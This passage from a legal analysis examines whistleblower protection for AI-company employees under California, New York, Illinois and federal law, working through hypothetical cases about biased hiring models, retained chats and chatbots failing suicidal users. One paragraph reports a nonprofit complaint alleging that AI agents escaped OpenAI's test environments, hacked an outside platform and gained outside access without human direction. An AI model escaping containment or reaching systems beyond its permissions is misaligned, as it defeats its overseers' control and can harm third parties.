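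The employer may also have to pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. This money went to the state when the court decided *Kolla's*, but under the current text it goes to the employee. LawAI calls the penalty meagre, and it is unlikely to deter a large frontier developer. Damages could cost a company far more, because AI staff can lose high salaries and valuable equity.

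Since 2024, according to the Californian employment law guide by Work Lawyers, the law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence. An employee who would rather not go to court can complain to the state Labor Commissioner, normally within a year of the retaliation.

### The clause in SB 53 that preserves the general statute

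Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, states that it does not "impair or limit" section 1102.5, and it expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of SB 53. Without this provision, a frontier developer might have argued that SB 53 had become the only whistleblower law for AI employees, since lawyers often argue that a specific statute displaces a general one on the same subject.

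The clause creates no new right, but SB 53's new duties gave every employee of a frontier developer more violations to report. For example, a salesperson who learns that the company has concealed a critical safety incident can report the concealment to the Office of Emergency Services, which qualifies as a government agency under the general statute even though SB 53's own list of recipients omits it. The clause also mentions violations of the whistleblower chapter itself, so even an employee with no right to use the anonymous channel could report that a large frontier developer had never set one up.

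SB 53 preserves the general statute, but that does not extend SB 53's own protection for warnings of danger. If the salesperson reports a catastrophic danger but no broken law, neither section applies.

### The hiring model

In the unlawful version of this case, the developer violates both federal law and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) by using the biased model on its own applicants. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted rules under FEHA on automated decisions, which took effect on 1 October 2025. They make clear that an employer can break the law by using an automated system that discriminates. They also make an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, and require employers to keep the system's data for four years.

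The engineer can report the problem to a manager, the state's Civil Rights Department or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and section 1102.5 applies to each report. FEHA separately forbids retaliation against people who oppose discrimination.

The engineer may also have good grounds for a report if the developer sells the model to other employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, whose software screens candidates for other companies. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Rita Lin allowed the FEHA claims to proceed on 22 June 2026. She found that the applicants had adequately alleged a connection to California, because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its tools there. The ruling does not establish that Workday discriminated, but it makes it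 more reasonable for an engineer at a Californian vendor to believe that selling a biased screening tool breaks state law.

In the lawful version, where a required technical certificate explains the gap, section 1102.5 may still protect the engineer's first report. A large gap between ethnic groups is a recognised sign of discrimination, and an engineer may not know whether the employer can justify the requirement. If the company's lawyers then show that it is justified, and the engineer accepts this but still objects that the result is unjust, the objection concerns a policy choice and is no longer protected.

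### The deleted chats

In the unlawful version, keeping the chats violates the California Consumer Privacy Act, and the engineer can report it to the Attorney General or the California Privacy Protection Agency. Section 1102.5 protects the report even if no user has suffered any loss.

Other laws may apply to an AI company's use of conversations. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a case against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes telephone orders for restaurants such as Domino's. A customer alleged that the company had intercepted her call and routed her name, address and card details through its servers. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston let claims proceed under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law. Under the test she applied, ConverseNow counted as an outsider to the call if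 it was capable of using the recording for its own purposes. An engineer whose company trains models on customers' calls could reasonably suspect a violation of the same law.

In the lawful version, the company does what its terms say, so an engineer who understands them and still thinks the practice is wrong has no violation to report. But if the company's statements about privacy are false or misleading, an employee who reports them is reporting a possible breach of consumer-protection law, even if the same use of the data would have been lawful with honest terms. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about the privacy of their conversations. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they claim that people at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent.

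### The chatbot and suicidal users

In the unlawful version, the lack of a suicide-prevention protocol violates SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law. Section 1102.5 protects a tester who reports this, and the tester does not have to show that anyone has died.

In the lawful version, the tester could argue that a protocol that predictably fails in very long conversations is not one "for preventing" suicidal content. A court might disagree and still find that the tester had reasonable cause to believe it. A bereaved family's ability to sue over a defective product would not by itself help the tester, because Section 1102.5 covers statutes, rules and regulations, and California's strict liability for defective products comes from court decisions.

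Another argument relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice can be unfair under this law even if no other law forbids it. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits are testing how far the law reaches. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which they filed on 12 November, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating it. The complaint describes AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and other agents that gained access to outside systems without human direction.

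If a court accepted that releasing a dangerous model can be an unfair practice, employees could present many more safety warnings as reports of lawbreaking, which would considerably narrow the gap for lawful harm. But the nonprofits have only made allegations so far. A company could also argue that a general ban on unfairness does not turn every objection to a product into a report of a violation, and the limits Liu described in *Kolla's* support that argument.

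Government lawsuits can make an employee's belief that conduct is illegal more reasonable. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, not including California, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write that many of the claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media. A tester who saw similar conduct could cite the suits as evidence that state attorneys general also consider it illegal.

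### The OpenAI executive and the "adult mode"

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes her calling the allegation "absolutely false". Both articles rely on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. No lawsuit by Beiermeister had come to light by early December 2026, so no court is known to have examined either account.

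The order of events does not show that her objections led to the dismissal. Even if they did, section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a violation of law. A warning that the company was about to break a child-protection law could meet that test, but an argument that adult content was bad for users or for the company would be a disagreement over policy.

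If her objections did qualify, *Lawson* would require her to show only that they contributed to OpenAI's decision to dismiss her. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination allegation anyway.

### The Figure AI safety engineer

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots. On 21 November 2025 he sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California. *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports his claim that the company abruptly dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He says it had rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. One of his warnings was that the robots were powerful enough to fracture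 a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). The company denies his allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

Gruendel claims both whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination, according to *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, technology blogger Mike Kalil's account of the suit. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling or settlement.

SB 53 does not help Gruendel, since Figure AI is not known to have trained a model large enough to make it a frontier developer. His warning that the robots could injure employees fits the general statute well, because California has detailed workplace safety laws. A whistleblower notice published by CSUDH, a California state university, also lists unsafe working conditions as a separate subject that employees can report. His warning about future customers may be harder to bring under the statute, because he would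 need to identify a consumer-protection or product-safety law that the company had violated.

The company's defence resembles PPG's. Under *Lawson*, if Gruendel proved that his warnings had contributed to his dismissal, the company could defeat the retaliation claim only by proving that it would have dismissed him for poor performance alone. The 90-day presumption could also help him if the dismissal did come within days of a protected warning.

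### A warning about future lawbreaking at xAI

A former xAI engineer's lawsuit also involves warnings about different kinds of harm. He filed it in a California state court on 9 June 2026. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

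The Thai news site RYT9, in a report of 11 June 2026, quotes the complaint's central argument, in which the engineer says he told xAI that neglecting safety practically guaranteed that the company would act unlawfully, with consequences ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons. This presents a general safety concern as a warning about lawbreaking, as section 1102.5 requires. But the statute refers to information that "discloses a violation", and a prediction that a careless company will eventually break some law is less specific than a report that it has broken one. The bias concerns may fit the statute more easily than the broader warnings if he can connect them to a decision or service that discrimination law covers.

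### What the general statute leaves out

Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports a harmful practice knowing that it breaks no statute, rule or regulation, however serious the harm. New York's public-danger standard would protect some of these reports.

**Contractors.** The section protects only employees, but California presumes that a worker is an employee for most purposes of the Labor Code. To rebut the presumption, a company must generally prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A freelance red-teamer who tests models for an AI developer may well be doing part of its usual business, and so be an employee, though the law exempts some professional and business-to-business services from this test. The section also treats a "client employer", a company that obtains workers through a labour contractor,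 as an employer. An agency's employee who works at an AI company can therefore have a claim against that company as well as the agency.

The section does not cover genuinely independent contractors. California's rule for fraud against the government is broader. Public.Law's *Government Code section 12653* reproduces a retaliation provision that covers contractors and agents as well as employees, with remedies that include twice the lost pay. A contractor could use it after reporting that a developer had made false claims about bias tests when selling a hiring model to a state agency, but would probably have no protection for reporting the same bias in a model sold to a private company.

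Section 1102.5 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee dismissed for giving a newspaper proof of a crime has no claim under it. An employee who also reports the crime to an agency is protected for that report, but would have to show that it contributed to the dismissal.

California's general statute does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". Training data, test results and model weights can be trade secrets, so a company could try to justify a dismissal by pointing to documents the employee took or passed on. A federal law gives some immunity for confidential disclosures to officials, but a careful employee would still hand over no more material than the report needs.

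An employee does not have to name the right statute when making a report. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a California appeal court allowed a prosecutor's claim to proceed although he had not told his superiors that he thought they were breaking the law. He had urged them to drop a murder case that he believed the evidence did not support. But the employee still needs reasonable cause to believe a law was broken, and must connect the facts to a law if the dispute reaches court. These requirements are hard to meet for an engineer who discovers a new kind of harm before any regulator has considered it. The engineer may learn whether the report was protected only after losing the job and suing.

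### Dismissal against public policy

California's courts have created a separate claim for employees fired in violation of public policy. It began with *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an oil company employee said he was fired for refusing to help fix petrol prices illegally. Because the claim is a tort (a civil wrong), the employee can seek compensation for emotional distress and, in serious cases, punitive damages.

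An employee's claim that a dismissal violated public policy must rest on a constitutional or statutory provision, or on a regulation that carries one out. The policy must benefit the public and not only the employee, and it must have been fundamental and well established at the time of the dismissal. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said his employer had dismissed him for objecting that it was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. Section 1102.5 did not then cover complaints made only to the employer, but the California Supreme Court allowed his public-policy claim because federal safety regulations governed the parts. He needed only reasonable suspicions of a violation.

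This claim helps an AI employee most when the law expresses a clear policy but does not quite cover the facts. The tester in the lawful chatbot case could argue that SB 243 establishes a policy against chatbots that encourage suicide, and that firing someone for reporting such a chatbot undermines that policy even if the operator has a protocol. The salesperson who warned of a catastrophic danger could make a similar argument from SB 53. The company would answer that the Legislature deliberately limited SB 53's protection to covered employees, and it is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

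The claim adds little in the other two lawful cases. Discrimination law permits the certificate, and privacy law permits training on properly de-identified chats, so neither engineer can easily point to a fundamental policy that the company violated. California's appeal courts have also excluded independent contractors from the claim because they have no employment to terminate. An employee who went to the press could try the claim, since it doesn't restrict who may receive a report. But the employee would need to show that public policy protected that choice, and the company could point out that the Legislature left journalists out of section 1102.5. The claim mainly covers dismissals, including forced resignations, so an employee who suffers only a poor review or a transfer will usually need to rely on a statute.

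### California's law for health facilities

In one industry, health care, California already protects people who report danger even when no law has been broken. Section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code forbids hospitals and other health facilities to retaliate against someone for complaining or reporting to the facility, its accrediting body or a government agency. The Legislature said it wanted to encourage people to report "suspected unsafe patient care and conditions". The section protects patients, employees, other health workers and members of the medical staff, many of whom are independent doctors rather than employees.

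If the facility knew about the complaint and acts against an employee or doctor within 120 days of it, the law presumes retaliation, but the facility can rebut this. Remedies include reinstatement and compensation for lost income, and the facility can face a civil penalty of up to $25,000.

Suppose a hospital gives its patients the chatbot from the third test case, and a nurse sees it agree with a patient who wants to die. The nurse can report this to the hospital or the state as unsafe care without knowing whether the hospital or the chatbot's developer has broken any law. The tester at the developer who found the same fault would have to connect it to a statute, a regulation or an established public policy.

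## New York's general law and the clause missing from the RAISE Act

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects private-sector workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. It may therefore protect a tester who reports that a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. The RAISE Act does not protect the tester, because its sponsors removed the whistleblower clause before the Legislature passed the bill.

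### No whistleblower section in the enacted text

The text that the New York State Legislature enacted in March 2026 has ten sections, numbered 1420 to 1429, which cover the duties of developers, the powers of the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and penalties. None of them forbids retaliation or contains the word "employee". The act also gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation.

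The RAISE Act does give employees somewhere to report a critical safety incident. The new office must set up a mechanism that any member of the public can use, although the office only has to review reports from developers. An employee who used the mechanism would rely on section 740 for protection against retaliation. The Act leaves that protection intact because it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law.

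Some secondary sources wrongly state or imply that the RAISE Act contains whistleblower protections. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists employee protections among the contents of the amended act. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists whistleblower protections among SB 53's obligations and describes the RAISE Act's obligations as the same apart from a more detailed safety framework and faster incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* includes whistleblower protections among the requirements that a federal draft shares with the California, New York and Illinois laws, which could also mislead a reader. The Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* correctly says that the New York act lacks these protections.

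### The clause in the original bill

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025. In an accompanying memo, he listed four things AI companies needed to do, including not firing employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The missing clause was section 1422 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It would have protected employees who told the developer or the state Attorney General about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". Employees needed reasonable cause to believe the risk existed, but the company did not have to be breaking the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or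 from a model that acted with limited human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

This threshold, like SB 53's, would have excluded all three test cases. But the clause covered far more people than SB 53 does. It protected corporate officers and employees in any job, and also contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It also bound the developer's contractors, so a testing firm hired by the developer could not have punished its own staff for a report about the developer's model.

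The clause was removed in late spring 2025. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described it as part of the bill on 12 May. Open States, a website that tracks state legislation, lists amended versions from 16 May and 9 June. The New York State Legislature passed the second version in June, and it has no section on employees. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a forum post from December 2025, attributes broad whistleblower protections to an earlier "A draft". If that means the 16 May version, the June amendment removed the clause.

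MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) quotes Bores as saying the clause was removed because his office believed New York Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in it. So Governor Hochul was not responsible for the deletion, but she could have added protection in December, when she wanted to bring the bill into line with California's law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) noted at the time that the California law protected whistleblowers. The final compromise adopted most of California's rules for companies but not its protections for employees.

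### Section 740 since 2022

Hochul herself signed the law that supports Bores's argument. Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021) reported that she approved a major expansion of section 740 on 28 October 2021, and it took effect on 26 January 2022. According to the business newspaper CNYBJ, an employee previously had to show that the employer had actually broken a law and that the violation created a substantial and specific danger. Now the employee needs only a reasonable belief that there is either a violation or a danger.

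The current text, which FindLaw reproduces, protects a worker who reports an "activity, policy or practice of the employer" that the worker reasonably believes

- violates a law, rule or regulation; or
- poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

"Employee" includes former employees and individual independent contractors who do work for the business, as long as they are not employers themselves. A freelance red-teamer can therefore bring a claim without first proving that the job is really employment, as they would have to in California. Former employees can also sue if a company penalises them for a protected report, and threatening to cancel their equity could count as a penalty.

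A worker can report to a supervisor or to a "public body". The statute defines public bodies to include agencies, courts, police, legislatures and members of Congress, which settles a question that SB 53 leaves open. The definition does not include journalists.

Before going to a public body, however, the worker must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. California's general statute has no such rule. New York's rule has five exceptions. The worker can skip this step if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or if the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor. The worker can also skip it if they reasonably believe that telling a supervisor would lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence or to physical harm, or that the supervisor already knows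 and will not act.

The last of these exceptions could matter a lot at AI companies, where managers often see the same test results as the testers. But a tester who relies on it has to predict what a manager will do, and may later have to convince a court that the prediction was reasonable.

Section 740 also protects workers who object to a practice or refuse to take part in it. Its clause on refusals refers back to practices that the worker reasonably believes to be illegal or dangerous. An engineer who refuses to work on a model because of a reasonable mistake about the law is therefore better protected in New York than in California.

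A worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost wages and other pay, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It can add punitive damages if the employer's violation was "willful, malicious or wanton". The employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the report. The text does not require the employer to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is California's standard. A worker who brings a claim with no basis in law or fact may have to pay the employer's legal costs.

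### What courts count as a public danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" was already in section 740 before 2022, so older decisions still help explain it. In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), an employee claimed retaliation for disclosing fraudulent billing. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that fraudulent billing did not meet the test. Today the employee could rely on the violation of law instead, but the case still suggests that even serious financial harm is not, by itself, a danger to health or safety.

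The danger may not have to threaten many people at once. In *Villarin v. Rabbi Haskel Lookstein School* (2012), an appeals court allowed a claim by a school nurse who said the school had dismissed her for reporting suspected abuse of a pupil. Other courts have looked for a threat to the public at large, so an employer can still argue that an isolated case is not enough. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* notes that courts have not required a catastrophe under similar wording in federal law.

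The amendment overturned the Court of Appeals' rule in *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996) that a reasonable belief in a violation was not enough. The court's decision in *Webb-Weber v. Community Action for Human Services* (2014) remains useful to employees. A senior manager at a social services organisation said it had dismissed her for reporting problems including falsified medication records and poor fire safety. The court let her case proceed even though her complaint did not name the specific law the organisation had broken.

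AI employees are likely to have the most trouble with the word "specific," because an argument that a company is releasing models too quickly describes a general risk. They would have a much stronger case if they showed that a particular model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, even if nobody has used the instructions yet.

### How the deleted clause compares with section 740

Bores's explanation is largely correct, and in several respects section 740 is better for employees than the clause he dropped.

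| | Deleted clause | Section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on the risk | Employees, former employees and individual independent contractors |
| What they can report | An unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, lawful or not | Any violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
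| To whom | The developer or the Attorney General | A supervisor or any public body |
| Telling the employer first | Not required | Usually required before going to a public body |
| Stopping employees from reporting | Expressly forbidden | Not expressly forbidden, but retaliation is |
| Main remedies | A temporary or preliminary injunction, and a penalty of up to $10,000 paid to the employee | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 and possible punitive damages |

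Most warnings of critical harm would also concern a danger to public health or safety, since a model that might kill 100 people is dangerous to the public. Section 740 also covers a danger to five people, which the deleted clause did not. But "if not all" is an overstatement, because the clause would have protected some reports that section 740 may not.

For example, the deleted clause would have covered a report that a model could steal $2 billion from banks on its own, even if the developer had broken no law. Section 740 probably does not cover such a report, because *Remba* suggests that a financial loss is not a danger to health or safety.

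A small chance of an enormous disaster is a harder case. The deleted clause covered risks that were "unreasonable *or* substantial", so an employee could have argued that even a 1% chance of thousands of deaths was unreasonable. Section 740 requires the danger to be substantial. A court might consider the number of possible deaths when applying that word, but the employee could not be sure that it would. This is probably the most important loss for staff who work on catastrophic risk, because many of their warnings concern events that are unlikely in any given year.

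Deleting the clause also removed protection for some people outside the AI developer. Section 740 covers only people who are paid, so it leaves out unpaid advisers. It also defines a supervisor as someone within the employer's own organisation. If a testing firm's employee warns the AI developer directly and the testing firm then fires them, they may not be protected, because they did not report to a supervisor at their own firm. The deleted clause expressly protected reports to the developer.

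Finally, the clause would have forbidden a developer to "prevent" an employee from reporting, which would have applied to secrecy agreements. Section 740 does not mention such agreements. A company could still be liable for retaliation if it punished an employee for breaking one by making a protected report, but an employee who stays silent because of the agreement has no grounds to sue.

New York employees also lack the anonymous channel and monthly updates on an investigation that SB 53 provides. But they do not need to work on safety to be protected when they report a danger, and the danger does not have to threaten more than 50 people. A salesperson in New York who warns that a model could kill 20 people can have a claim, while a safety researcher in California who gives the same warning may have none unless a law has been broken.

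### The three test cases in New York

In the unlawful version of the hiring model example, section 740 applies because the engineer is reporting discrimination that violates the law. The section's definition of law includes local statutes, so an engineer in New York City could also report a missing audit under Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias and to publish a summary of the results.

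In the lawful version, any required audit has also taken place. As in California, the engineer may be protected for a first report made on a reasonable suspicion of discrimination. After learning that the practice is lawful, the engineer would have to show a danger to health or safety, and losing a job opportunity does not normally count as one.

The engineer who finds the deleted chats can also use section 740 in the unlawful version. The section's definition of law covers state statutes, not only New York's, so an engineer in Manhattan could report a breach of the California Consumer Privacy Act. The company has also told users it had deleted chats that it kept, which may violate New York's ban on deceptive business practices.

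In the lawful version, users may object to the company's practice, but it is hard to identify a danger to anyone's health or safety. A different privacy problem might qualify, such as a model revealing the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. An engineer could report that physical danger without having to show that the company had broken a privacy law.

New York's general law makes the most difference in the chatbot case. MultiState reports that New York adopted a law in May 2025 requiring AI companions to have protocols for users who express thoughts of self-harm, so in the unlawful version of the case, the tester can cite a New York statute as well as California's.

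In the lawful version, where the company's protocol fails in very long conversations, the tester does not need to argue that the protocol is legally inadequate. The danger is specific because the tester can identify the model, the conversation length at which the protocol fails and what the model then tells users. It is also a danger to health, and separate deaths over several months can count because section 740 has no single-incident rule.

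The company would probably dispute that the danger is substantial. It could argue that such conversations are a tiny fraction of the total, or that the users were already at risk. The tester would answer that even a rare failure can affect many people when millions use the product. The tester has the better argument if the failure happens reliably in tests, but a weaker one if it happened once and nobody could reproduce it.

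The tester would normally have to tell a supervisor before contacting an agency. If the danger is imminent, or if the supervisor has seen the results and decided to release the model anyway, the tester can go to the agency directly. Evidence that children were using the chatbot could also allow this.

The same standard would have helped Robert Gruendel, the Figure AI engineer, if he had worked in New York, because his warning about customers' physical safety would not have had to involve a violation of law.

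### Illinois

Illinois has a comparable standard. Its general Whistleblower Act, as amended from 1 January 2025, protects employees who report a practice to a government agency or a supervisor if they believe in good faith that it violates state or federal law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The tester in the lawful chatbot case would have a good argument in Illinois too, but the engineers in the lawful hiring and privacy cases would face the same difficulty as in New York.

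According to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois followed California rather than New York on whistleblowers. According to METR, SB 315 copies SB 53's bans on retaliation and on contracts that suppress reports, and protects the same kind of covered employee. It adds Illinois's emergency management agency to the list of recipients of reports, whereas SB 53 omits California's equivalent.

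These provisions add little to the general act on bias, privacy and ordinary consumer harm. They mainly help employees who report that a developer has broken SB 315 itself. The law amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against an employee who discloses such a violation in good faith, and METR points out that the amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure. It may therefore protect an employee who goes to a journalist, which neither SB 53 nor section 740 does.

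The amendment could also protect an employee who speaks to the independent auditor that SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire every year. Auditors are not on the list of recipients for a covered employee's warning of catastrophic danger, but they are well placed to act on evidence that a company has ignored its own safety framework. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements follow a year later. During 2027, an employee could report that a company had concealed a critical safety incident, but a company that broke a promise in its safety framework would not yet be violating the Illinois law.

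## Federal whistleblower law and the proposed AI statute

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private employers, as Tech Policy Press points out. Congress has passed separate protections for particular subjects, often after a scandal or a disaster. An employee who wants federal protection must find a statute that covers the subject of the report. Most of these statutes protect reports of legal violations, but a few also protect reports of danger.

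| Subject | Main federal statute | What an employee can report | Danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job discrimination | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Unlawful discrimination in employment | No |
| Investor fraud | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Dodd-Frank Act | Securities violations and, under Sarbanes-Oxley, some other fraud | No |
| Consumer products | Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act | Violations of product-safety law | Only indirectly |
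| Aviation | AIR21 | Violations of aviation safety rules | No |
| Railways | Federal Railroad Safety Act | Violations and hazardous conditions | Yes |
| Motor vehicles | MAP-21 | Defects, non-compliance and failures to notify | Yes, if it is a defect |
| Federal contracts | Two contractor statutes | Misuse of contracts, related violations and public dangers | Yes |

The table omits privacy because the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal law against deceptive handling of personal data, has no whistleblower clause.

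### Job discrimination

Title VII forbids employers from punishing an employee who has "opposed" an employment practice that the act prohibits. Courts require only that the employee reasonably believed the practice was unlawful. The engineer in the unlawful hiring case meets this test by telling a manager that the model discriminates against applicants.

A Title VII retaliation claim is harder to win than one under California law. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the employee must prove that the punishment would not have happened without the complaint. Title VII also caps compensatory and punitive damages at a combined $300,000, even against the largest companies. An older civil rights law, section 1981, has no cap and covers retaliation for opposing racial discrimination.

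Title VII covers only employment. If the same model set loan interest rates, the engineer would have to rely on the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which protects some employees of lenders and their suppliers. Neither act covers a report that a chatbot gives poorer answers to speakers of one dialect.

### When a safety problem becomes a securities complaint

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the act may cover employees of publicly traded companies with AI products.

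A privacy or safety problem can become a securities complaint if the company told investors something false about it and the false statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose a company states in its annual report that it never trains models on deleted chats. The engineer who finds the chats in the training data has evidence that the statement is false, even if the training was lawful and the company was honest with its users. The tester could make a similar complaint if the company had told investors that its suicide-prevention protocol worked in long conversations.

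Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, took this approach in 2021. She gave the SEC internal research on harms such as Instagram's effects on teenage girls and argued that the company had misled investors about them. The approach works only if the company made a sufficiently specific false statement. Courts usually treat a general claim to "take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead an investor.

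The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and lets employees go straight to federal court. It also applies at private companies, since they too can defraud their investors. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer at a private laboratory who tells only a manager about the false statement therefore has no protection under Dodd-Frank, and usually none under Sarbanes-Oxley.

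Once the laboratory becomes publicly traded, however, Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to supervisors and members of Congress as well as to federal agencies, and the company cannot force the employee to take a retaliation claim to private arbitration. Under *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the employee needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, not that the employer meant to retaliate. A listed company must also publish regular disclosures about its business and risks, which give employees more statements to compare with what they know. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are already publicly traded.

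An SEC rule also forbids anyone, including a private company, to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements.

### Is a chatbot a consumer product?

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 protects employees of manufacturers, distributors and retailers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of product-safety law. The protection covers reports to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general.

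This standard covers some dangers that no specific rule prohibits. A manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it learns that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Concealing the risk is illegal even if no safety rule governed the product's design, so a tester who knows that managers have hidden such a risk can report a violation of law.

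However, the law defines a consumer product as an "article", which suggests a physical object. A talking toy with a chatbot easily fits that definition, but an app may not. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product-liability claims over a chatbot app after her son's suicide. The ruling concerned state liability law and did not interpret the federal definition. The tester could cite it, but a court might still hold that the chatbot's developer does not manufacture consumer products. In that case, the tester's reasonable belief may not help.

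### Aviation, rail and motor vehicles

The transport statutes differ on whether they protect reports of hazards that break no law. AIR21, the aviation statute, protects reports of an actual or alleged violation of a Federal Aviation Administration order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on aviation safety. It has no separate clause for hazards. An engineer who reports a dangerous weakness in an AI system for pilots would have to connect it to one of those rules to be protected.

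The rail statute goes further by protecting employees for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition" as well as for reporting violations. The condition does not have to be illegal or threaten any minimum number of people. Employees can also refuse to work in hazardous conditions, but only if the danger is imminent and they have no reasonable alternative.

The motor-vehicle statute, part of the 2012 law MAP-21, protects employees of manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships who give their employer or the Department of Transportation information about "any motor vehicle defect". An engineer who reports that driving software fails to detect pedestrians at dusk would not have to identify a broken standard. If the engineer works for a separate AI company that wrote the software, the engineer would also have to show that the company counts as a parts supplier. The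 rules for commercial trucking protect complaints only if they relate to a violation of a safety regulation, but they also let a driver refuse to operate a vehicle because of a reasonable fear of serious injury.

### The federal public-danger standard

For decades, federal law has protected government employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that staff shortages had made parks and roads less safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2010, the same court held that the law protected her statements about traffic safety.

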